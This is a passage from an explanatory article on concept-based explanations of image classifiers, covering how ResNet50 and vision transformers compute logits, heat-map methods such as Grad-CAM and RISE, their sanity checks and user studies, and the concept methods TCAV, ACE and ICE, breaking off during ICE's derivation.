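# Concept-based explanations of vision networks: CRAFT, MACO and the question of what a model sees

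## How an image classifier works and what a heat map shows

Concept-based explanation methods try to identify which visual features an image classifier relies on. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its builders choose the labels and the training photographs, but they do not write the rules that connect a picture to a label. Those rules are implicit in the millions of numerical weights that training produces. The usual tool for studying a single prediction is the heat map, or attribution map, which scores each part of the picture by its influence on the prediction. Concept-based methods instead break the network's internal numbers down into recurring components, called concepts, in the hope that each matches a feature a person could recognise.

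*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labels "shovel". The paper compares two methods of explaining the mistake. A heat map marks the region that counted most towards "shovel" but doesn't show why an astronaut should count towards that label. CRAFT, the paper's method for extracting concepts, marks two regions and attaches the concept "dirt" to one and "ski pants" to the other. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people tend to wear ski pants while they shovel snow from a driveway. Fel and colleagues suppose that the training photographs contained no astronaut's trousers, and that the suit therefore activated the component for ski pants.

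Fel, Picard and colleagues complain that heat maps "show where the model looks but not what it sees". "Where the model looks" is a figure of speech for the pixels that affect the score, and "what it sees" for the pattern those pixels produce in the network's internal numbers. In the abstract of the version of *CRAFT* (2023) presented at a computer vision conference, they write more cautiously that heat maps have proved of limited practical use, "presumably because" they leave out what the model sees.

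The label "ski pants" comes from Fel and colleagues, not from ResNet50 or CRAFT. CRAFT returns a list of numbers and a set of image crops that score high on it, and they chose the label by interpreting such crops. Someone else might have chosen "padded fabric" or just "legs", which would have made the explanation about driveways harder to support. They write that CRAFT "suggests" the explanation, and they acknowledge in an appendix that some concepts are hard to label and may invite confirmation bias, the habit of accepting an explanation because it fits what one expected.

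### From pixels to logits

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained ResNet50 on a version with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't indicate which pixels show the shovel. Any pattern that tends to occur with the label can therefore help reduce the error, even if it isn't part of the object, which is how trousers might come to count as evidence for a shovel.

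A neuron, the basic unit of such a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In ResNet50 that function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same input, and its output becomes the input of the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations.

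ResNet50 is a convolutional network. Its layers apply small grids of weights, called filters, at every position of their input, so that one filter checks for the same local pattern all over the picture. The results for one filter form a map of where that pattern occurred, and each such map is a channel. ResNet50 also has shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output; He and colleagues introduced them because very deep networks were otherwise hard to train. As the picture passes through the 50 layers, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows:

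| Stage of ResNet50 | Grid of positions | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224 × 224 | 3 (red, green, blue) |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second group of layers | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Third group | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Fourth group | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Fifth group | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| After global average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |
| Output | – | 1,000 logits |

Channels in later layers tend to respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined an earlier eight-layer network by collecting the pictures that activated each channel most strongly. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. In the fifth layer, some channels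 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in a range of poses. This is why researchers mostly apply concept methods to late layers, where they can hope to find a concept like "trousers".

At the end of the fifth group, ResNet50 has 49 grid cells with 2,048 numbers each. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the 49 cells. The result is a single list of 2,048 numbers, which records how strongly each channel responded on average and no longer records where. This list is the penultimate layer. From it the network computes one logit per class, the raw score of that class, as a weighted sum plus a constant:

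logit = w·a + b

Here a is the list of 2,048 pooled activations, w is the class's list of 2,048 weights, b is the class's constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A last function, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total over all classes. The probability of "shovel" can therefore rise just because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated pictures to represent a class, so they used the logit instead.

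The other main type of classifier is the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues built it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by applying a design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. It cuts the picture into square patches (a picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then mixes information between patches. Attention can connect opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. In place of pooling, the vision transformer has one extra list, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and is used to compute the final scores. CRAFT assumes that a layer outputs no negative numbers. The ReLU ensures this in ResNet50, but a transformer layer can output them.

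### Activations as points in a space

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Likewise, a picture's 2,048 pooled activations specify a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Nobody can visualize that space, but distances and directions in it are calculated the same way as in two or three dimensions. Pictures that the network processes similarly lie close together.

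A direction in this space is also a list of 2,048 numbers, one weight for each channel. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how strongly that weighted combination of channels is present in the activation. Suppose a layer had only two channels, and take the direction (0.6, 0.8). A crop with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A crop with activations (4, 0) scores only 2.4, although its first channel is stronger. A direction can therefore represent a combination that no single channel represents. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) defines a concept vector as a direction whose dot product with an activation indicates how far the activation embodies the concept. The formula for the logit has the same form, so every class already has its own direction, w, in the penultimate layer.

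An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus gives some early support to the idea that a visual feature, such as a dog's left eye, corresponds to a direction in activation space. They masked the left eye in five photographs of dogs facing the camera, recorded how the activations changed, and counted how often the changes disagreed in sign (up or down) between one dog and another. In the fifth layer the disagreement score was 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts, so removing the same part pushed the activations of different dogs in roughly the same direction. Five dogs are not many, and the score ignores the size of the changes. In the seventh layer the gap almost closed (0.068 for the left eye, 0.073 for random parts), which Zeiler and Fergus suggest may be because the upper layers mainly distinguish between breeds.

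Studying a layer in this way means cutting the network f in two at that layer, so that f = h∘g. The first part, g, maps the picture x to its activations g(x), and the second part, h, maps the activations to class scores. If the cut is at ResNet50's penultimate layer, h is just the weighted sum above. If the cut is earlier, h contains further layers, and the relation between a direction and a logit is more complicated.

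### Two ways to make a heat map

Many heat maps come from gradients. Simonyan and colleagues start from an imaginary classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights show how much each pixel matters. A real network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves almost like one for very small changes to a particular picture. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. A large derivative, positive or negative, marks a pixel where a slight change moves the logit a lot. The heat map shows the size of the derivative at each pixel, taking the largest of the values for the three colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, so it is very fast.

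*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It averages the derivatives within each channel to get that channel's weight, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is as coarse as the layer's grid, which is 7 × 7 cells for ResNet50, and software enlarges it to cover the picture.

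For a network that ends in global average pooling, one can check exactly what such a map contains. Write a₁ to a₄₉ for the activations at the 49 cells. Since a is their average, the logit splits into one term per cell:

logit = b + (w·a₁ + w·a₂ + … + w·a₄₉) / 49

Selvaraju and colleagues show that in this case their method uses the class weights w, up to a constant factor, so the map displays these 49 terms with the negative ones removed. The map accurately shows which cells raised the logit, but each term adds up 2,048 products into a single number. A cell full of dirt and a cell full of trouser leg can therefore have the same colour on the map even if their totals come from entirely different channels. The heat map keeps the location information that pooling discards, but it merges the channels, which pooling keeps separate. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed the effect in a picture of a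 cat and a dog. Their map found the cat easily but did not make clear why the network classified it as a "tiger cat" in particular, and they had to combine it with a finer gradient map to bring out the stripes.

The alternative to gradients is to hide part of the picture and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a dog with a ball and recorded the probability of the correct class, "pomeranian", at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

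Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts at once and at random. Their method made the heat map in the astronaut example. It starts from a grid of 7 × 7 cells, switches each one on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the picture, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. The soft, large patches are deliberate, because switching single pixels on and off can throw a classifier's scores about for no good reason. The picture is then multiplied by this mask, which darkens the parts that are off, and the classifier scores the result. For ResNet50 they repeat this with 8,000 masks. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

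importance of a pixel = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M = 1 at that pixel ]

Here M is the random mask, x ⊙ M is the masked picture, f is the probability of the class, and E is the average. Each pixel is visible in about half of the masks, so its score is an average over about 4,000 trials. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the formula is exact only for masks that are fully on or off, whereas the smooth enlargement leaves some pixels partly dimmed. RISE needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works on any classifier, but it needs thousands of runs per picture, and chance variation between the masks can make the map noisy.

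One of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples resembles the astronaut example. A ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. That is plausible, but the role of colour is their inference. The map can't separate the sheep's colour from its coat or outline, because all three occupy the same pixels.

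To get from there to a claim like "ski pants", researchers have to extract components from the activations and then rank them by their effect on the logit. The ranking is a separate step because a component can respond strongly without having much effect on the logit. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Researchers then locate each component in the picture and visualise it with crops or generated images, so that a person can try to name it. Finally, they have to test whether the named concept matches what the network computes, and whether knowing it helps anyone predict what the network will do with the next picture.

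## Why a heat map does not say what the model saw

Concept methods take much more work than a heat map. Researchers who think the work is worthwhile usually argue that heat maps often do little to help people understand a classifier because they don't show which feature it detected in the highlighted pixels, and that an explanation should therefore identify that feature. The evidence that heat maps often do little to help is fairly good, but the evidence that the missing feature is the reason is much weaker. Even if it is the reason, a list of features wouldn't necessarily help people more.

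### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A heat map can't explain what a network has learned if the map would look the same without the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (a saliency map is a heat map). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained a new network on pictures whose labels had been shuffled. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its heat maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain the relation between pictures and labels.

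Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps passed because they changed a good deal when the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient map discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Its maps hardly changed even when Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the whole network, and neither did the maps made by multiplying them with Grad-CAM maps. Selvaraju and colleagues had used this product to bring out the stripes of their "tiger cat". Their map is therefore weak evidence that the network used the stripes, even though the stripes are in the photograph.

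Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. The two look very similar. Someone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will see the bird's outline and accept it as the explanation, which is confirmation bias. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values have a related problem, because a picture multiplied by noise is still visible in the result. In the map for one test picture, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer agreed with the original map.

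Later work has made the test look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that it rewards any map that changes, including one of pure noise. They also show that a good map should sometimes stay the same. Randomising the upper layers of f = h∘g changes h but not g. If g doesn't respond to a pixel, the score can't depend on that pixel whatever h is, so a faithful map must leave it blank both before and after randomisation. When they hid regions of the picture and measured how well each map predicted the change in output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task, since guided backpropagation also passes on custom pictures in which only one of several objects determines the label.

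So the test is a poor way to rank methods, but it still shows that a heat map may look sensible because of the photograph rather than the network. Passing the test also doesn't make a map useful, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and people can still learn nothing from it.

### What people learn from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measure what people learn by asking them to predict the classifier. A participant studies five pictures, each with the network's answer and a heat map, and then guesses the network's answer for seven new pictures without heat maps. Each person does this three times. The maps are missing from the test because a map could simply give the answer away. The pictures include as many wrong answers by the network as right ones, so that someone who just names the animal correctly will score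 about 50%. The score for a method, its utility, is a ratio:

utility = accuracy of people trained with the explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In all, 1,150 people took part online, about 30 for each method in each of three scenarios. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, unrelated to the network, to check whether any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention.

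In the first scenario, a network tells huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, because its builders trained it on biased photographs. In the second, a network separates two plant families by their leaves, a task from palaeobotany. Colin and colleagues chose families that differ in details such as veins and leaf margins, and not in overall shape. In the third, ResNet50 often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and participants try to work out when. These are the scores as Fel and colleagues tabulate them in *CRAFT*:

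| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients (gradients added up between a blank picture and the real one) | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Hiding one patch at a time | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
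| Control (unrelated to the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%, which is a large gain for fifteen examples. SmoothGrad and the hidden patches also helped significantly. On the leaves the gains were smaller, and only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients clearly beat no explanation. On the foxes, no heat map helped. The differences between the groups there were not significant, so the scores below 1 don't show that the maps did harm. With 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

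Heat maps are therefore of some use. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) found much the same in a review of 68 user studies. Heat maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they also often had no effect or made it worse. They helped less often when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI.

Researchers want to predict what a classifier will do, but people who use one at work more often need to know whether to believe it, and the results on that question are worse. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people, who were not told the names of the classes. When participants saw one prediction about a bird photograph with its Grad-CAM map, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet pictures, the figures were 71% and 55%. There was no group without explanations, so some of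 this trust may have had nothing to do with the maps, but the maps clearly did little to help participants spot the errors.

Kim and colleagues then showed participants four maps for the same picture, one for each of four candidate classes, and asked which class was correct. Participants chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly, but 26% of the time when it had not, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Maps for correct predictions may simply look more coherent. Most participants were lay people, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts might use the maps differently.

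Studies with professionals are not much more encouraging. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave the heat map the lowest average rating of the explanations they tried. These ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants examined radiographs, then saw a heat map, and then the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was right, they were significantly more accurate after seeing the diagnosis than after seeing the radiograph alone. But the diagnosis had given them the answer, so the heat map may not have contributed to the improvement.

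### Why location is sometimes enough

The husky heat maps also lacked content, yet people learned the rule from them, and anyone who thinks that missing content is the problem has to explain why. The likely reason is that the feature was obvious from the region. If the map covers the ground and leaves out the animal, and the ground is white in the pictures labelled "wolf", the viewer can infer that the feature is snow because there is no other obvious candidate.

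The viewer still hasn't learned exactly what the network responds to. It could be the texture of snow or any large bright area. Both guesses predict the network's output equally well on more outdoor photographs of huskies and wolves, but they give different predictions for a husky in front of a white studio wall. Whether the viewer understands the network well enough therefore depends on which pictures are used to test that understanding.

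Colin and colleagues give the ear as a contrasting case. If the map for a fox, or for one of two similar dog breeds, highlights the ear, the network might be responding to a pointed tip, a narrow base, or something else about the ear. These guesses lead to different predictions about the next animal. Both classes have ears, so knowing that the ear matters barely helps someone predict the network's output.

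The leaves fall somewhere in between, and they show that "where" and "what" are less separate than the slogan suggests. The plain gradient was among the worst maps for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that this depends on how fine-grained the maps are. The gradient breaks up a broad patch of snow into confusing specks, but it can pick out a vein or the edge of a leaf, which a coarse Grad-CAM map blurs. A map that marks locations finely enough to trace the veins also shows the viewer something about shape.

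### Other reasons a map might fail

Colin and colleagues looked for evidence that the heat maps failed on the foxes because of missing content. For each method, they cut out patches at the places it marked as most important and calculated how similar the patches from the two classes look, using a measure that approximates human judgement. The similarity was 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves. Across methods and scenarios, usefulness fell as similarity rose. They suggest that above some threshold of similarity, heat maps may stop being useful, however faithful or simple they are.

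The numbers fit the theory but don't establish it. The three scenarios also differ in ways other than similarity, such as the pictures and the kind of rule a participant has to discover, and any of these differences could produce the same correlation. In the paper's appendix, integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, at least as high as any method on the foxes, yet it helped people significantly. If there is a threshold, it varies between tasks.

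A rival explanation is that the maps on the foxes were unfaithful, meaning that they marked the wrong pixels. Colin and colleagues checked this with the deletion score, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the class score falls. The maps on the foxes were not noticeably less faithful than the others, and over the two scenarios where maps helped, the most faithful methods were if anything among the less useful ones. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. These results count against the rival explanation only as far as one trusts the measures. Their known weakness is that removed pixels have to be replaced with some filler, and the choice of filler favours methods that use the same one internally.

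Another possibility is that people can't read the maps. Colin and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as a rough measure of a map's complexity, and found no difference between the fox maps and the others. *HIVE* gives more reason to suspect that people have trouble reading the maps. One of its classifiers, BagNet, adds up the values in a heat map for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. To name its answer, participants only had to pick the most strongly coloured of four maps. With the birds, they succeeded 50% of the time when BagNet was right and 30% when it was wrong. The maps looked too similar to the human eye. Unfaithfulness can't explain the failures, because the maps contain the numbers that decide BagNet's answer.

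The fox task may also be too hard for any explanation of this kind. People without explanations did about equally well on both tasks, scoring about 60% on the foxes and 62% on the huskies. But the husky network follows a rule that can be stated in one word, and nobody knows whether ResNet50's confusions between foxes follow any rule that a person could learn from fifteen pictures. CRAFT, which does supply content, also scored below 1 on the foxes. This result would be expected if the task were too hard, but it also fits the view that heat maps lack content, if CRAFT's concepts were the wrong content.

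Fel also takes seriously the possibility that the problem lies with the networks. If a network classifies foxes by a strategy unlike any that people use, people may not understand even an accurate explanation of it. He therefore trained networks to imitate human explanations, and reports that they adopted more human strategies and became more accurate. This training changes the network, so it doesn't help someone who has to understand an existing one.

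### From location to content

If missing content is what limits heat maps in cases like the fox's ear, adding content will help only if people read it the way the network uses it. *HIVE* includes two classifiers that offer a kind of content, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They compare regions of a picture with stored patches from training photographs and give explanations of the form "this part looks like that one". For correctly classified birds, participants picked the right class 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% with Grad-CAM heat maps. Kim and colleagues had to simplify the displays and adapt the task to each method, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't favour content. The problem is probably that the classifiers' measure of similarity doesn't match people's judgments. The correlation between ProtoTree's similarity scores and the participants'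 own ratings was 0.06, which is close to zero.

An explanation can also give users the wrong kind of information. One surgeon complained of the heat map that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". A list of visual features wouldn't answer that complaint, because the surgeon wanted to know how far to trust the system.

Location is still useful when an explanation identifies the content. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who had concept explanations were 75% accurate, and those who also had heat maps were 81.7% accurate. The sample was small and the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but a benefit from heat maps is plausible. A person who reads that "dirt" counted towards "shovel" will still want to see which part of the picture the network treated as dirt, at least to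 check whether it is dirt.

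## Hand-picked concepts and the first automatic methods

A simple way to find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras is to collect pictures of stripes and look for what their activations have in common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. (Been Kim, who led this work, is not the Kim of the *HIVE* studies.) Two later methods, ACE and ICE, extract concepts without hand-picked examples, and CRAFT builds on both.

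### TCAV: testing a concept that someone has chosen

TCAV needs a trained network, a class, and pictures of the concept. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels, and the pictures don't have to come from its training data. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. "Arms" scored as more important than the other concepts, probably because people in photographs are often holding the dumbbell.

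The researcher also collects random pictures, and g turns both sets into activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups with a flat boundary, which would be a straight line if each picture had only two activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. If the boundary separates new pictures well, the layer encodes the concept, but TCAV still has to measure the concept's effect on the logit.

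It does this by calculating how the logit changes when a picture's activations move a tiny distance along v. For a picture x and a class k, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v

Here hₖ is the part of h that computes the logit of class k, and ∇hₖ(g(x)) is the list of that logit's derivatives with respect to the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the derivatives for one zebra photograph are (1, −0.5), the sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a small step towards "striped" raises the logit. If they are (0.5, −1) for another photograph, the sensitivity is −0.5 and the same step lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the logit rises:

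TCAV score = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k)

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every picture towards the class, and a score near 0 means that it pushes almost every picture away. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. In the penultimate layer, the score can only be 0 or 1, because the logit's derivatives there are the class weights w for every picture, which makes the sensitivity the same for all of them.

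Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

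To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The share of wrong captions differed between networks. A network that relies on captions should do badly without them, so accuracy on pictures without captions showed approximately what each network had learned to use. The TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people heat maps from two of the networks and asked how important the image and the caption were. Participants ranked the two correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They didn't do the same task with TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have learned more from those.

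Other evidence suggests that the scores track something real. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports TCAV scores for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They were clearly positive for the dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They found that a sign typical of level 2 had a fairly high score for level 1, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2.

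But TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Few people trying to explain why a network called an astronaut a shovel would think to collect pictures of ski pants. If the list of candidates omits the feature that matters, TCAV will still rank the others, and users can't tell from the scores that something is missing.

### How the result depends on the examples

Even when the guess is right, the vector depends on which pictures represent the concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, learned vectors for 32 concepts twice, from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The network, a classifier of scenes, was the same both times. They compared each pair of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. These are their results for three of the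 concepts:

| Concept | Ranking quality, ADE20k | Ranking quality, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Box | 83.0 | 80.1 | 0.086 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |

Ranking quality is the percentage chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. Both "rock" vectors ranked pictures of rocks fairly well in their own collections, yet they pointed in unrelated directions. The average similarity over all 32 concepts was about 0.08, and for two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions it would also be close to 0.

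This is possible because a linear classifier uses whatever separates the pictures it receives. If the rocks in one collection lie on beaches and those in the other on mountains, sand will help the classifier with the first collection and snow with the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ in this way; dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. A researcher can't assume that different vectors give similar TCAV scores, although they could. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

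The vector also depends on the choice of pictures without the concept. Kim and colleagues contrasted stripes with dots and meshes instead of random pictures, which gives a vector for what distinguishes stripes from other textures. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues tested expert-labelled medical concepts on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random skin pictures as the contrast, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with pictures in which the experts had marked the concept as absent, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" then had a positive similarity with only one other concept, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared the same contrast pictures. They concluded that neither set of medical vectors gave meaningful scores.

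A vector can also pick up a second concept that tends to occur with the first. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to detect striped triangles. "Red" got a high TCAV score, but the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have needed the colour. The "red" vector also partly represented "triangle". The significance test does not catch this error, because it changes only the random pictures between runs, not the concept pictures.

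A concept can also have different effects in different layers. In the melanoma network, "ruler" seemed to raise the score for cancer in one layer and lower it in another, although the linear classifiers were almost equally accurate in both. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the direction of the effect was completely inconsistent across layers in only 2.1% of cases and considerably inconsistent in 14%. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers.

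More pictures solve only part of the problem. Experiments in *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a variant that adds heat maps, suggest that using 30–50 examples of a concept is reasonable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way. If a concept has almost no effect on a picture, its sensitivity is close to zero, and a tiny change in the vector can turn a "no" into a "yes". A researcher might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging over runs reduces this variance. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. They also argue for training one vector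 on all the available pictures instead of splitting them between runs.

### ACE: concepts from pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed the need to guess by taking the examples from the class's own pictures. Their method, ACE, needs only a trained network and some pictures of one class. They applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network, using 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes.

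ACE first uses a simple program to cut each picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. The program does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the large segments can capture whole objects and the small ones textures. For 50 pictures, this gives about 7,250 segments. ACE resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey, and records the activations in a late layer. The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps.

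The raw clusters are noisy, so ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre and deletes clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures, such as a patch of grass that fills one photograph. The remaining clusters are the concepts. TCAV then ranks them by their importance to the class, using their segments instead of hand-picked examples.

For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys were more important to the network's prediction than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. Someone choosing concepts by hand could easily have overlooked this feature. The researchers also pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random onto a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so the segments carried enough information for a correct answer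 even without the object's normal arrangement.

About 30 people took part in each of two tests of ACE's concepts. In one, they looked for the odd one out among six pictures, and were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. In the other, they compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described the concept in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

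The clusters look coherent by these figures, partly because ACE keeps only the segments nearest the centres. It keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of the 7,250, so participants never saw the doubtful cases. Agreement on names is also much lower than the coherence scores. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would lead to different guesses about a picture showing only a hand.

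The grey padding may distort the clusters. An irregular segment on a grey background has a sharp outline that wasn't in the photograph, and the network's activations reflect the outline and the grey area as well as the content. Two segments could therefore be clustered together because their shapes are similar. The edge between segment and grey still creates contrast even though the grey value, 117.5, becomes zero when the network rescales its input. Fel and colleagues raise the reasonable concern that the padding "could introduce biases", but this remark doesn't show how large the effect is. Resizing also distorts the segments because it ignores their proportions.

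Clustering also forces each segment into a single concept. If a segment shows both a tyre and the asphalt under it, k-means assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre. The three scales soften this restriction, since a finer segment may show the same tyre without the asphalt. But ACE can't describe a segment as mostly tyre with some asphalt. Clustering can also make the opposite error and split one concept into several. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently.

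### ICE: concepts from the cells of a feature map

After ACE discards most segments, nobody can work out how much of the network's prediction the remaining concepts account for. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) designed ICE to make this measurable, and described it in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE takes whole pictures from one class, without cutting them up, and collects their activations at the last convolutional layer, before pooling averages the grid cells (49 per picture in ResNet50).

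ICE stacks the cells of all the pictures into one table A, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to approximate A by UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one cell, so a cell can be mostly tyre with some asphalt. A cluster assignment would be a row of U with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

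Because pooling and the final weighted sum are both linear, the logit splits up by concept:

logit = b + ū₁(w·W₁) + … + ūᵣ(w·Wᵣ) + remainder

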